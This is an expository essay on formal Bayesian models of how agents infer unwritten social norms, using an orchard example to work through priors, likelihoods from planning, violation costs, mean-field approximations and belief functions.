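# Formal models of social norms for agents: probabilities over rules and costs of violation that depend on belief

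## What does it mean for an agent to be unsure which social rules are in force?

Social norms are the shared, mostly informal rules of a group about how its members may behave. Computer scientists build formal models of them so that robots and programs can work in a group without breaking its rules, and psychologists build similar models to describe how people work out how to behave in an unfamiliar place. In both fields, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. In the models described here, the agent starts without a list of the rules, though many other models take the simpler approach of giving it a full one. The agent assigns a probability to each rule that might hold, revises those probabilities as it watches others, and gives more weight in its own choices to the rules it considers more probable.

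Suppose a newcomer enters an orchard where there are already a few others. The ground is divided into coloured patches, one for each of them, but anyone can walk anywhere. Apples are good to eat and easy to reach, yet every so often one of the others walks past a ripe one. The newcomer is standing next to an apple itself, so it must soon decide whether a rule explains this or that walker just doesn't like apples. It will go hungry needlessly if it holds back when there is no rule, and it will wrong somebody if it eats when there is one.

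This orchard is a simplified version of the test world that Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, put together from parts of Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind. In their version an apple is worth 1 unit of reward and any action costs 0.01, so leaving a ripe apple within reach looks like throwing reward away. Oldenburg and Tan treat such apparent lapses of self-interest as the raw material for learning norms. The lapses are ambiguous, though, and taste is only one of the rival explanations. Apples in their world regrow faster where more apples surround them, so a picker who thinks ahead might leave a thin patch alone for its own later benefit. (That explanation is weaker than it sounds, since somebody else may eat the apple in the meantime.)

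### Norms, prohibitions, obligations and sanctions

In these models, a norm is a rule that classifies an agent's behaviour as compliant or violating but leaves violations possible. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment where an AI agent joins a community with a hidden rule, walls block movement, but a move that breaks the rule goes through and is met with disapproval. The coloured patches in the orchard work the same way. The newcomer therefore can't find the rules by checking which moves succeed, because nearly all of them do.

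A norm is also more than a shared habit. Walkers may all go around a puddle to keep their feet dry, but no one would object if a newcomer walked through it. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, study norms that prescribe, recommend or prohibit something. They leave out regularities like the puddle example because an observer can learn them just by counting.

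Two kinds of norm apply in the orchard, prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition forbids causing a certain effect. The main example here is "do not step onto a spot that holds an apple on someone else's land", which we write as ν (nu), the symbol also used for norms in general. An obligation requires an agent to reach a goal within a set time once a triggering condition comes true. A river runs past the orchard, and apples regrow more slowly as it gets dirtier. Oldenburg and Tan therefore oblige agents that look like cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30 percent of it is dirty. Another obligation requires farmers to pay their cleaner in apples. A set of norms that are in force together, such as these three, is a normative system, N.

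The distinction between prohibitions and obligations is a logical convenience, since any prohibition can be restated as an obligation to avoid something, but it matters in practice to someone learning the rules by observation. An observer has to infer a prohibition from what people don't do, such as picking apples, and an obligation from what they do when a particular condition arises. A newcomer who arrives while the river is clean could watch the person responsible for cleaning it all afternoon without learning that the obligation exists.

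An agent can also learn about rules from sanctions, which are visible responses that punish or disapprove of an act. Suppose somebody picks an apple on a neighbour's patch and the neighbour shouts. The shout may deter the picker from doing it again, but *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasises what onlookers, and people who later hear the gossip, learn from it about what the group considers normal. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that people can read an angry gesture as displeasure without overhearing the conversation. Still, a shout doesn't prove that a rule exists. The neighbour might be spiteful, or might be defending a private opinion that nobody else shares, and Cranefield and colleagues reserve a small probability for punishments of that sort.

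### Why the newcomer has to work the rules out

Most everyday rules are unwritten and differ from place to place. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, such as those for behaviour in an office or a park. Societies differed in how permissive they were overall and in how they judged particular behaviours in particular situations. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A machine given a fixed list of manners would therefore get some of them wrong in some places from the start, and more of them wrong over time.

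Social rules vary even between buildings. Li and colleagues describe a new employee at a care home who must learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is all right to change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. No manual covers these rules, so the employee learns them from what others do and from the corrections people get when they make mistakes. A care robot there would have to learn them too.

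A newcomer that can ask which rules are in force probably should. But Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, list reasons why being told can fail even for rules that a society has codified. Communication may be too limited to transmit the whole set, or the newcomer and its hosts may have no common vocabulary for it. Cranefield and colleagues add that an informant may be malicious.

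The newcomer also can't always work out the rules from what would be good for the orchard. A thoughtful stranger might guess the rule "Don't strip the last apples from a patch." But groups also keep what the literature calls silly rules, norms that people follow or enforce although their content has no direct effect on welfare. Oldenburg and Tan's agents, for example, must consider a rule against moving while facing east, which a newcomer could not infer by thinking about apples.

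### The orchard as a Markov game

To specify what the newcomer doesn't know, the models first describe everything else as a Markov game, in which several agents act in steps, change a shared state and each collect their own reward. The state describes the orchard at one moment, including where everyone stands, which trees carry fruit and how dirty the river is. At each step every agent takes an action, such as moving or cleaning, and the current state and all the actions together determine the probability of each next state. The game is called "Markov" because the orchard's earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities once the current state is given. Each agent's reward is a number that represents its individual desires, so an agent that dislikes apples would get little or nothing for eating one. An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in every situation.

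This description doesn't include norms. Two orchards could have the same trees, river and tastes among their people, and still run under different rules. The difference would show up only in people's policies, that is, in what they did with the options they had. A newcomer unsure of the rules may know how apples grow, what each action costs and what it wants for itself, and may see everything that happens, but it doesn't know which rules, if any, shape the others' policies. The norm-augmented Markov game of Oldenburg and Tan is an ordinary Markov game in which each agent also has beliefs about shared norms and costs for violating them. "Belief" here means a probability that the agent stores and revises, and doesn't imply an inner life.

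### One use of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability after an observation. Say the newcomer starts by giving ν, the rule against taking apples on other people's land, a probability of p = 0.05. This starting value is the prior, and 0.05 is also the figure that Oldenburg and Tan give to every candidate rule. Now one of the others walks past a ripe apple on a neighbour's patch. The newcomer needs two more numbers, both invented for this example. If ν is in force, a walker leaves such an apple alone with probability 0.9. If there is no rule, a walker leaves it with probability 0.3, because some people don't like apples. These are likelihoods: each is the probability of the observed behaviour on the supposition that a given explanation is true. The revised probability, or posterior, is

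$$P(\nu \mid \text{walks past}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.14.$$

The same calculation is easier in odds, the ratio between the probabilities of two explanations. The prior odds of "rule" against "no rule" are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. Walking past the apple is three times as probable under the rule, so the first walker triples the odds to 3 to 19. The posterior after each walker serves as the prior for the next, so if a second and a third also walk past, the odds rise to 9 to 19 and then 27 to 19, a probability of about 0.59. If a fourth walker stops and eats, which on the same figures has probability 0.1 under the rule and 0.7 without it, the odds fall by a factor of seven and ν drops to about 0.17.

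The tripling depends on the three walkers being different people. Suppose the same person goes past three times, and that the 0.3 and the 0.9 describe fixed differences between people, so that 30 percent never want apples and 90 percent would always keep to the rule if it existed. Then the second and third walks add no evidence, because someone who dislikes apples will dislike them all day, and the odds stay at 3 to 19. The newcomer therefore needs to watch different people to tell a rule from a taste. A desire belongs to one person, but in Tan and Ong's account a norm is a constraint that everyone in the place shares, so evidence about it can build up across people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems and institutions together, summarises this way of identifying norms as looking for collective behaviour that individual desires leave unexplained.

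The calculation above considers only two explanations, but there would be more in a real orchard. The apple may also have been left alone because of a rule against picking in thin patches, whoever owns the land. To distinguish that rule from one about ownership, the newcomer would have to see what people do in thick patches or on their own land.

### From watching to acting

The full procedure runs in a loop of four steps.

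1. List the candidate rules. Oldenburg and Tan generate 68 of them, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, by combining things an agent can observe (apples, land, dirt, who looks like a cleaner) with a range of numerical cut-offs. One of the 68 is a rule about rules, which obliges an agent to sanction anyone who violates a norm. A rule missing from the list can never gain any probability, however plain the evidence for it.
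2. Update the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule as the others act.
3. Charge for violations in proportion to belief. When the newcomer considers taking the apple, it subtracts from the apple's reward a violation cost C, weighted by the probability p that the rule is in force.
4. Act, and go back to watching. The others may be learning too, in which case whatever the newcomer does with the apple becomes evidence for them.

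Few of the models have all four steps, and the third is most often missing or different. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, the agent ranks the candidate norms by their odds and obeys a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones, with no cost to consider. The newcomer in *NormGym* incurs a penalty only when it is sanctioned. Tan and Ong stop after the second step because they study how people judge whether a norm exists.

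### Two lines of work

The older line of work comes from research on multi-agent systems (groups of interacting programs), where the problem is called norm identification. In *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues designed an agent that infers the norm for using a park without being told it. That group's methods relied on sanctions, so they had little evidence to use in a society where people mostly comply. Oren and Meneguzzi, in a paper that first appeared at a workshop in 2013, instead studied compliant agents, looking for states they avoid even though a route to their goal passes through them. In 2016, Cranefield and colleagues used Bayesian updating to combine evidence from sanctions and compliant behaviour. A survey passage in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also mentions an alternative to probability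 based on Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an agent assign belief to a group of hypotheses without dividing it among them.

The other line of research comes from cognitive science. Bayesian Theory of Mind models how an observer infers the beliefs and desires behind an action by considering which ones would have made it probable. Tan and Ong added norms as another hidden cause alongside desires. In their opening example, a stranger in a foreign cafeteria sees someone carry a tray across the room and wonders whether that person enjoys returning trays or has to. Five years later, Tan and Oldenburg combined the two lines in the norm-augmented Markov game, where an agent must both infer the rules and plan its own actions under them.

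## What is the probability of a norm a probability of?

If the newcomer in the orchard gives the rule about neighbours' apples a probability of 0.14, that must be the probability that something is true. For rain, it is clear what that something is, because by evening it has either rained or it hasn't. It is less clear for a rule, since people can keep a rule they don't believe in, or believe in one and break it daily. Oldenburg and Tan define a norm by behaviour, so that it holds if people's actions, taken together over a whole episode, fit the rule often enough.

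### A norm as a function

Oldenburg and Tan define a norm as a function ν that takes an agent's history and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation, so a narrow miss and a flagrant breach both return 1. The history consists of the orchard's state and the agent's own action at each step. Because it leaves out other agents' actions, a rule such as "punish anyone who breaks a norm" works only if the state records who broke which norm.

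A prohibition is a pair, ⟨Prohib, Post⟩. For the rule about neighbours' apples the two parts are

$$\text{Prohib} = \text{Move}(m, c), \qquad \text{Post} = \text{Apl}(c) \wedge \text{Foreign}(c).$$

Here m is the agent, c is a square of ground, and Move(m, c) is the action of moving m onto c. Apl(c) is true when the square holds an apple, Foreign(c) is true when it lies on somebody else's land, and ∧ means "and". Prohib picks out the actions to inspect and Post describes the forbidden effect. The function returns 1 when the agent takes one of those actions and Post is true in the state that results. Walking onto a neighbour's bare ground is therefore fine, and so is walking onto one's own apple. (Read literally, the apple must still be there when the agent arrives, so a program that removes it during the move would have to check a moment earlier.)

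An obligation has three parts, ⟨Pre, Post, τ⟩. The cleaner's duty looks like this:

$$\text{Pre} = \text{Dirt}(r) > 0.3 \wedge \text{Look}(m) = \text{cleaner}, \qquad \text{Post} = \text{Cleaned}(m, r), \qquad \tau = 20.$$

Dirt(r) is the dirty fraction of the river r, and Look(m) is the role that the agent's appearance suggests. Pre is the trigger and τ (tau) is the deadline in steps. Post now stands for the goal that discharges the duty, whereas in a prohibition it stood for the forbidden effect. If s_t is the state at step t, and s_t[Pre] means that Pre is true in that state, the agent is in violation at step t when

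$$s_{t-\tau}[\text{Pre}] \text{ is true and } s_{t-\tau+j}[\text{Post}] \text{ is false for every } j = 1, \dots, \tau.$$

Say the dirt passes 30 percent at step 100. A cleaner who does nothing is still compliant at step 119 and in violation at step 120. (In the formula that Oldenburg and Tan print, an index runs past the present step, so the version above follows their description in words.)

### When a norm counts as true

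The function only sorts behaviour. For a norm to have a probability, there must also be a condition under which it is in force, and Oldenburg and Tan supply one in their first equation:

$$P_i(\nu) = P_i\left(\frac{1}{HM}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(1-\nu(h_j^t)\bigr) \ge 1-\varepsilon\right).$$

Agent i holds this belief. There are M agents and H steps, and h_j^t is agent j's history up to step t. Since ν is 0 for compliance, 1 − ν adds one to the total for each compliant step, and dividing by HM gives the share of steps that comply. The tolerated share of violations is ε. The probability of a norm is therefore the probability that the agents, taken together, will comply in at least a share 1 − ε of all steps.

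One of Oldenburg and Tan's experiments has four agents and runs for 300 steps, which makes 1,200 agent-steps. If ε were 0.05, an illustrative value, the norm could still hold with 60 violations. One agent could commit all 60 by breaking the rule in a fifth of its own steps. The newcomer is also one of the four agents, so it is partly predicting its own behaviour.

A worse problem is that most of those 1,200 steps count as compliance only because nobody is near a neighbour's apple. Suppose people have only 50 chances to take one and do so every time. They have still complied in 1,150 of the 1,200 steps, or 96 percent, so the norm counts as true even though they broke it at every opportunity. The obvious fix is to count only the occasions on which someone could have broken the rule, which lowers the share to zero in this example.

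None of this affects the simulations, because they don't use ε. Oldenburg and Tan never give it a value, and their agents update their beliefs without it, by considering how the others would act if they knew the norm and planned around it. The 0.14 is therefore closer to the probability that the others are acting on the rule than to the probability that a count will exceed a threshold. The two usually agree, but they differ in some of the cases below.

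### From single norms to sets

The orchard may have several rules at once, so the newcomer also needs probabilities for whole normative systems. Oldenburg and Tan set the prior of a set N to the product of its members' priors:

$$P(N) = \prod_{\nu \in N} P(\nu).$$

Two norms with priors of 0.05 get 0.0025 together. If norms hold independently of one another, this is the probability that at least those two hold, whatever else does. The probability that exactly those norms hold needs a further factor for each candidate left out:

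$$P(\text{exactly } N) = \prod_{\nu \in N} P(\nu) \prod_{\nu \notin N} \bigl(1 - P(\nu)\bigr).$$

With a single candidate norm ν, there are two possible systems, one with no norms and one with ν. The short formula gives the empty system 1, because a product without factors equals 1, and gives the other 0.05, for a total of 1.05. The long formula gives 0.95 and 0.05, which add up to 1. With all 68 candidates, the short formula's values add up to about 27.6. If they were rescaled to add up to 1, a norm that the agent was certain of would have a probability of only one half, because the sets with it and the sets without it would have the same total probability. Oldenburg and Tan's agents keep a separate probability for each norm, so the error probably does no harm in practice, but summing over sets of norms requires the long formula.

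The long formula also implies that the newcomer arrives 97 percent sure that the orchard has at least one rule on the list, even though its prior for each rule is only 0.05. The probability that none of the 68 rules holds is 0.95 to the power of 68, or about 0.03. The newcomer expects 3.4 of the rules to hold.

Both formulas assume that the norms are independent, but the candidates on this list can't all be. Seven of them forbid all movement while the river is too dirty, with cut-offs from 30 to 60 percent. Anyone who obeys the 30 percent version also obeys the other six. If that version is true, all seven are, so the probability that all seven hold should equal its prior, 0.05. Multiplying the seven priors instead gives less than one in a billion.

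### Broken limits, habits and idle rules

If two in three drivers on a road exceed its speed limit of 50 but hardly any go above 60, then compliance with the official limit, counting only time on the road, is one third. For any reasonable ε, the limit of 50 isn't in force and a limit of 60 is. This is the right answer for someone about to pull out into the traffic. But the police can still fine a driver doing 55, and many speeders would admit they are breaking a rule.

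The walkers who avoid the puddle raise the opposite problem. They comply perfectly with "don't walk through the puddle", so it counts as a norm, because the truth condition doesn't exclude habits that people's own desires already explain. Bayesian updating gives the newcomer some protection against inferring a rule. People would avoid the puddle with or without one, so seeing them do it hardly raises the odds of a rule, but it doesn't lower them either.

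A norm can also be true only because its condition never occurs. In the orchard, if the river stays clean all day, nothing triggers the cleaner's obligation, so ν is 0 at every step and the norm is true. The contrary norm, that cleaners must keep away from a river more than 30 percent dirty, is true for the same reason. A newcomer who thought the river had a 60 percent chance of staying clean all day would have to give both norms a probability of at least 0.6, although the prior for every candidate is supposed to be 0.05. Oldenburg and Tan drop candidates whose conditions can't occur, which doesn't help when a condition could occur but doesn't. Li and colleagues avoid the problem in *NormGym* by making the shortest route to the goal break the norm in every test episode, so an agent can't score well merely because the norm never applied.

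### Why a regularity might be enough

The truth condition therefore describes a regularity in what people do, and it can hold even if nobody thinks that anyone ought to do anything. The "ought" enters the model through the violation cost C, which represents how strongly an agent is motivated to comply with norms it believes in.

There is a decent defence of this, which is that people can coordinate by predicting one another, without any reference to duty. Oldenburg and Tan describe the prior over norms as a "correlating device", meaning that it ties together an agent's expectations about different people. Suppose the newcomer gives ν a probability of 0.5 and uses the earlier likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3. It then expects any one walker to leave the apple with probability 0.6. Because a shared rule would affect every walker, the probability that two walkers both leave it is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 ×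 0.09 = 0.45, rather than the 0.36 it would be if their choices were independent. Once the first walker has left the apple, the newcomer expects the second to do so with probability 0.75. Predictions like these can be enough to act on. A driver abroad needs to know which side of the road others will take, but doesn't need to know whether they feel obliged to take it.

I find this convincing for traffic and less so for punishment.

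A newcomer that mistakes the habit of walking around a puddle for a rule loses little by following it, but it does wrong if it scolds somebody for wading through. It may also imitate others pointlessly. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a language-model agent among others that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol in each message. The others also had quirks that nobody enforced, such as using the made-up word "velmish". The newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm, even when copying carried an explicit penalty. Designs that drew the newcomer's attention to refusals reduced the copying but didn't end it. By Oldenburg and Tan's truth condition, these newcomers made no mistake if everyone in the group used "velmish" every time.

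### What people do and what they approve of

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, define social norms as a community's evaluations of behaviour, which mark some acts as good and others as bad. An evaluation is social when people expect any representative member of the community to share it. Hadfield and Weingast use a separate term, normative social order, to describe whether people follow these evaluations. A community has a normative social order when its members' behaviour systematically follows the shared evaluations and this pattern is an equilibrium, which roughly means that nobody gains by being the only one to deviate.

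Hadfield and Weingast's model of law shows why the evaluations have to be public. A seller deals with two buyers, each with a private view of what counts as cheating. Losing one buyer's trade for a period is not enough to deter the seller, but losing both is. A buyer also loses by boycotting, so neither will do it without expecting the other to join in. The buyers therefore need a common way to sort the seller's acts into breaches and non-breaches, and each must know that the other uses it. Hadfield and Weingast compare it to a spam filter, which sorts e-mail into two classes.

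Oldenburg and Tan's ν is the same kind of two-way sorting, and they credit an earlier paper by Hadfield and Weingast for the idea. The two accounts differ on what puts a given sorting in force. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, the puddle rule is not in force because nobody disapproves of wading. The stairs rule is in force even in an office that has never had a fire, provided that colleagues would disapprove of someone who took the lift. If drivers don't disapprove of driving at 55, the social norm is looser than the law, even though a public institution still labels that speed unlawful.

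Writers often add sanctions to this definition. Drawing on Hadfield and Weingast, Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification backed by observable sanctions. In *NormGym*, the sanction is 1 − w, where w is 1 for a permissible move and 0 for an impermissible one, so every violation brings a visible sanction and nothing else does. Hadfield and Weingast leave the means of enforcement open, and include disapproval, refusal to trade and organised force. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, go further and describe norms as collective patterns of sanctioning. Their agents learn to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved from the sanctions they see, and have a built-in motivation to punish as the group does.

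Norms are harder to observe when they are defined by approval or punishment instead of behaviour. Anyone with a record of the orchard can count compliant steps, but an evaluation can't be observed until somebody voices it, and nobody has much reason to do so where everyone complies. The behavioural definition is more practical for an agent that only has to predict the others and fit in. An agent that has to judge or excuse them needs a definition closer to Hadfield and Weingast's.

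### Is one number enough?

Whichever definition the newcomer uses, it ends up with a single probability for each norm, and that probability can be nearly the same whether the newcomer has no evidence or conflicting evidence. Suppose two newcomers both start at 0.5. One has seen nothing yet, so it stays at 0.5. The other has watched eleven different people beside a neighbour's apple, of whom seven walked past and four ate. With the likelihoods used before, each person who walks past multiplies the odds by three and each person who eats divides them by seven, so the second newcomer ends up at 0.48.

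Dempster-Shafer theory uses belief functions to distinguish how much evidence supports an answer from how much is merely compatible with it. Suppose that picking a neighbour's apples is either obligatory, optional or forbidden. Each piece of evidence distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of these answers. The belief in an answer is the mass on that answer alone, and its plausibility is the total mass on all sets that include it. With no evidence, all the mass is on the full set of three, so "forbidden" has belief 0 and plausibility 1.

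The case for using belief functions on norms concerns what people say about the rules. A Bayesian hearer needs a prior for what a community believes, and critics object that there is no data to base one on, because nobody can observe beliefs as they observe dice. A hearer can at least estimate how often people speak truthfully in a given situation by considering how often it would do so itself. If that estimate is 0.9, the hearer assigns 0.9 of the mass to the speaker's claim and 0.1 to the full set of possible answers. That 0.1 supports no particular answer, which is the main difference from treating it as the probability that the claim is false.

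Suppose one speaker says that picking is allowed, another says that it is forbidden, and the newcomer trusts each at 0.9. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses pair by pair and assigns each product to what the two claims have in common. The speakers' claims contradict each other, so the rule discards their product of 0.81. That leaves 0.09 for "allowed", 0.09 for "forbidden" and 0.01 for the full set, which the rule rescales to add up to 1. "Forbidden" now has a belief of 0.47 and a plausibility of 0.53, a much narrower interval than the uninformed newcomer's, which was the widest possible.

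The formal argument rests on six axioms for merging testimony. Merging should build on what speakers agree about, and neither the order nor the grouping of statements should matter. Hearing the same statement twice should change nothing, no speaker should be able to erase all the others, and the hearer should never accept two incompatible answers. Dempster's rule violates the axioms about repetition and about one speaker erasing the others. The proposed repair keeps a little doubt about every speaker and tracks which statements the hearer has already merged. Merging is still undefined when two bodies of testimony overlap and neither contains the other, as when two friends who have both talked to the same neighbour compare notes.

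A Bayesian can meet most of these demands. Conditioning on the same statement twice changes nothing, the order of evidence doesn't matter, and two incompatible answers can't both have a probability above one half. No speaker's statement cancels the others' as long as the hearer always allows that a statement might be false. The axioms therefore don't settle the matter, which depends instead on the complaint about priors. Oldenburg and Tan's priors are openly subjective, which answers the complaint only for people who accept subjective priors.

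The Bayesian has a better reply on ignorance and conflict. If the likelihoods are right, the two newcomers should respond almost identically to the next walker, whatever the history behind their numbers. If the likelihoods are in doubt, a newcomer can spread its belief over possible rates of compliance. A newcomer that considers every rate equally probable expects the next person to comply with probability 0.5, and raises this to 0.67 after one compliant act. One that began the same way but has since seen ten people comply and ten not also expects compliance with probability 0.5, but another compliant act raises this only to 0.52. A Bayesian can also notice that the split of seven to four had a probability of less than 2 percent under each explanation, which suggests that a third explanation is missing from the list.

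The interval is also of limited use when an agent has to act. In the axiomatic proposal, the hearer accepts an answer once the midpoint between its belief and its plausibility reaches 0.9. For "forbidden", the midpoint is 0.5 both after no testimony and after the two contradictory speakers, so both newcomers treat the apple the same way. The difference between their intervals is more useful while they can still ask questions. A newcomer who has heard nothing can ask anybody, but one who has heard two confident, contradictory answers has to find out why they differ, and may learn that the rule applies only to farmers.

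## How does watching others change the probability of a rule?

The likelihoods in the orchard example, 0.9 for leaving an apple if there is a rule and 0.3 if there isn't, were made up. A program has to calculate such numbers itself, for each of 68 candidate rules and in whatever situation comes up. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer does this by planning. It works out which moves would benefit a walker if a given rule were in force, and from that how probable the walker's actual move was.

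### From plans to probabilities

At every step the newcomer, agent i, sees the state s and the actions of everybody else. It then revises the probability of each set of norms N:

$$P_i^{t+1}(N) = \frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h, s, N)\; P_i^{t}(N)}{P_i^{t}(a_{-i} \mid h, s)}.$$

The subscript −i stands for everyone except i, and h is the history so far. This is Bayes' rule again, with a set of norms in place of a single one. The likelihood is π, the probability that the others would act as they did if N were in force. The denominator averages that probability over all the sets, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

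To calculate the likelihood, Oldenburg and Tan assume that the others know for certain which norms hold and plan their actions around those norms. This is the strictest form of shared normativity. The assumption can easily be false, but it gives the newcomer a definite planning problem to solve for each walker.

The solution is a number Q for each action, the total reward a walker can expect from taking that action now and planning well afterwards. For a prohibition ν,

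$$Q^{\nu}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R^{\nu}(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\nu}(s')\bigr].$$

T gives the probability of each next state s′, R is the walker's ordinary reward minus a cost C if the move breaks ν, and V is the value of the best action available in s′. The discount γ is 0.9 in the simulations, so an apple ten steps away is worth about a third of an apple now. Once an obligation is triggered, the planner ignores apples and earns 1 for reaching the required goal.

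Finally, the newcomer assumes that a walker picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

$$\pi(a \mid h, s, \nu) = \frac{\exp Q^{\nu}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q^{\nu}(s,a')}.$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution. It makes better actions more probable but none impossible. Q is divided by a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. Oldenburg and Tan set the temperature to 1, which allows for many mistakes that their simulated agents never make, since those agents always take the action with the highest value.

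### How many walkers does it take?

Suppose a walker stands beside a ripe apple on a neighbour's land and can either take it or leave it for good. The apple is worth 1, leaving it is worth 0, and both moves take the same effort. Without a rule, the walker leaves the apple with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. If ν is in force, taking the apple is worth only 1 − C, so each abstention multiplies the odds on the rule by

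$$\frac{1+e}{1+e^{\,1-C}}.$$

The newcomer starts by giving the rule a probability of 0.05. Oldenburg and Tan count a rule as learned at 0.95, so the odds must rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. With C = 1, the cost they use for breaking a prohibition, each abstention multiplies the odds by 1.86, so the newcomer must see ten. With C = 5, each multiplies the odds by 3.65, and five are enough.

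| Cost assumed in others | One abstention multiplies the odds by | Abstentions needed | One violation divides the odds by | Abstentions that one violation cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 10 | 1.46 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 6 | 2.72 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.65 | 5 | 41 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.72 | 5 | 5,900 | 6.6 |

The cost in the first column is what the newcomer supposes other people lose by breaking the rule, not what the newcomer itself would lose. It determines how fast the newcomer learns, because an abstention is evidence for the rule only to the extent that the rule makes abstaining more probable. Since 27 percent of walkers would leave the apple even without the rule, an abstention can multiply the odds of the rule by at most 1 + e, or 3.72, however high the cost. A violation can lower the odds by any factor if the cost is high enough.

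Overestimating people's commitment is therefore risky. Suppose the rule exists but breaking it has a cost of only 1, so half of the walkers take the apple. A newcomer who assumes a cost of 1 reaches a probability of 0.95 for the rule after about fifty walkers. A newcomer who assumes a cost of 5 grows more and more certain that no rule exists, because each pair of one taker and one abstainer divides its odds for the rule by 11. At that assumed cost, the rule becomes more probable only if at least 74 percent of walkers comply. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the true cost is 5 and the newcomer assumes 1, it still reaches the right answer, but needs about ten walkers instead of five.

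Each abstention is strong evidence in the example partly because the walker has only one chance to take the apple. If the walker can step away and come back for it later, it loses only the value of the delay, which is 0.19 of an apple at a discount of 0.9. One step away from a neighbour's apple is then much weaker evidence of a rule. The newcomer needs to see eight such steps if it assumes a violation cost of 5, and sixty if it assumes a cost of 1. The temperature matters just as much. With a single chance again, but a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1, walkers would hardly ever pass up a free apple by accident, so two abstentions would be enough at either cost.

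The formula also treats every choice as independent, so ten people who each walk past an apple once count the same as one person who dislikes apples and walks past ten times. This problem can't arise in Oldenburg and Tan's simulated world, because an apple is worth 1 to everybody.

### One rule at a time

With 68 candidates there are 2⁶⁸ possible sets of norms, about 3 × 10²⁰, and the newcomer would have to plan separately for each one to get its likelihood. Even if it somehow knew that at most five rules were in force, it would face 11 million sets. Oldenburg and Tan therefore use a mean-field approximation, which gives each norm its own probability and revises it as if no other norm existed:

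$$P_i^{t+1}(N) \propto \prod_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} \tilde P^{\,t+1}(\nu), \qquad \tilde P^{\,t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h, s, \nu)\,\tilde P^{\,t}(\nu).$$

Here 𝒩 is the full list of candidates, and the tilde marks an approximate probability. The likelihood on the right assumes that ν is the only norm in force. The formula doesn't specify what ν is compared with, but a world without norms is the natural choice. With that choice, 69 plans are needed instead of 3 × 10²⁰.

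The mean-field approximation loses what statisticians call "explaining away", the drop in one explanation's probability when another turns out to account for the same evidence. For example, one rule might forbid picking on other people's land and another might forbid picking in thin patches. Each has a prior of 0.05, and the assumed cost of breaking either is 5. Five walkers then leave apples unpicked in a neighbour's thin patch, where both rules forbid picking. If the newcomer considers all four possible sets of rules (neither, one, the other, both), they should end up 99 percent sure that at least one rule holds but only 51 percent sure of each. The chance that both hold is 3 percent. The mean-field approximation instead counts all five abstentions as full evidence for each rule, which raises each probability to 0.97, so the newcomer adopts both.

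Three more walkers then leave apples in a neighbour's *thick* patch, where only the ownership rule applies. The exact calculation raises the probability of that rule to 0.98 and lowers that of the thin-patch rule from 0.51 to 0.07, although nobody has touched a thin patch since. The ownership rule now explains the first five abstentions, so they provide hardly any evidence for the thin-patch rule. The mean-field newcomer keeps its probability for the thin-patch rule at 0.97 because the three new walks don't involve thin patches, so it will needlessly pass up its own apples.

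Obligations can cause the same mistake. A cleaner hurrying to a filthy river walks past one apple after another because of her duty to clean it. The newcomer assesses every rule against picking apples as if the cleaner had no duty, so the newcomer considers each of those rules more probable.

Oldenburg and Tan suspect that the approximation led their learners to learn logically overlapping rules. Some overlap doesn't make a newcomer's beliefs false. For example, the ban on moving beside a river more than 30 percent dirty entails the 40 percent version. But a planner that believes both will count the violation cost twice. As a remedy, they suggest first finding probabilities for single norms and then combining them into sets. That would work in the example above, because only two rules have risen far from their priors, which leaves only four sets to compare. It would be harder if thirty rules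 had risen together.

### What a shout is worth

A newcomer learns slowly from watching what people abstain from, and can learn faster if people react when somebody breaks a rule. The 2016 model of Cranefield and colleagues uses both kinds of evidence. It replaces the orchard with a graph, a map of places joined by links, on which travellers choose routes from a start to a destination. The candidate rules are formulas in temporal logic, a notation for what must or must not happen along a sequence. A rule can require or forbid a visit to some place, either on every route or only after the traveller has passed through another place. It can also require or forbid going to a particular place directly after another.

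Such rules overlap a lot. For example, if a path forks in two, forbidding the left branch amounts to requiring the right one. Because the candidate rules don't exclude one another, their probabilities needn't add up to 1. Cranefield and colleagues instead track the odds of each rule against a single alternative, that there are no norms. They consider each rule alone, so their method also loses explaining away.

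The plan part of the update uses no rewards. It supposes that a share c of journeys are norm-compliant, with the traveller choosing at random among the routes that obey the rule. On the remaining journeys the traveller ignores the rule and chooses among all routes. If K routes lead to the destination and k of them obey the rule, then seeing a traveller take an obedient route multiplies the odds by

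$$c\,\frac{K}{k} + (1-c),$$

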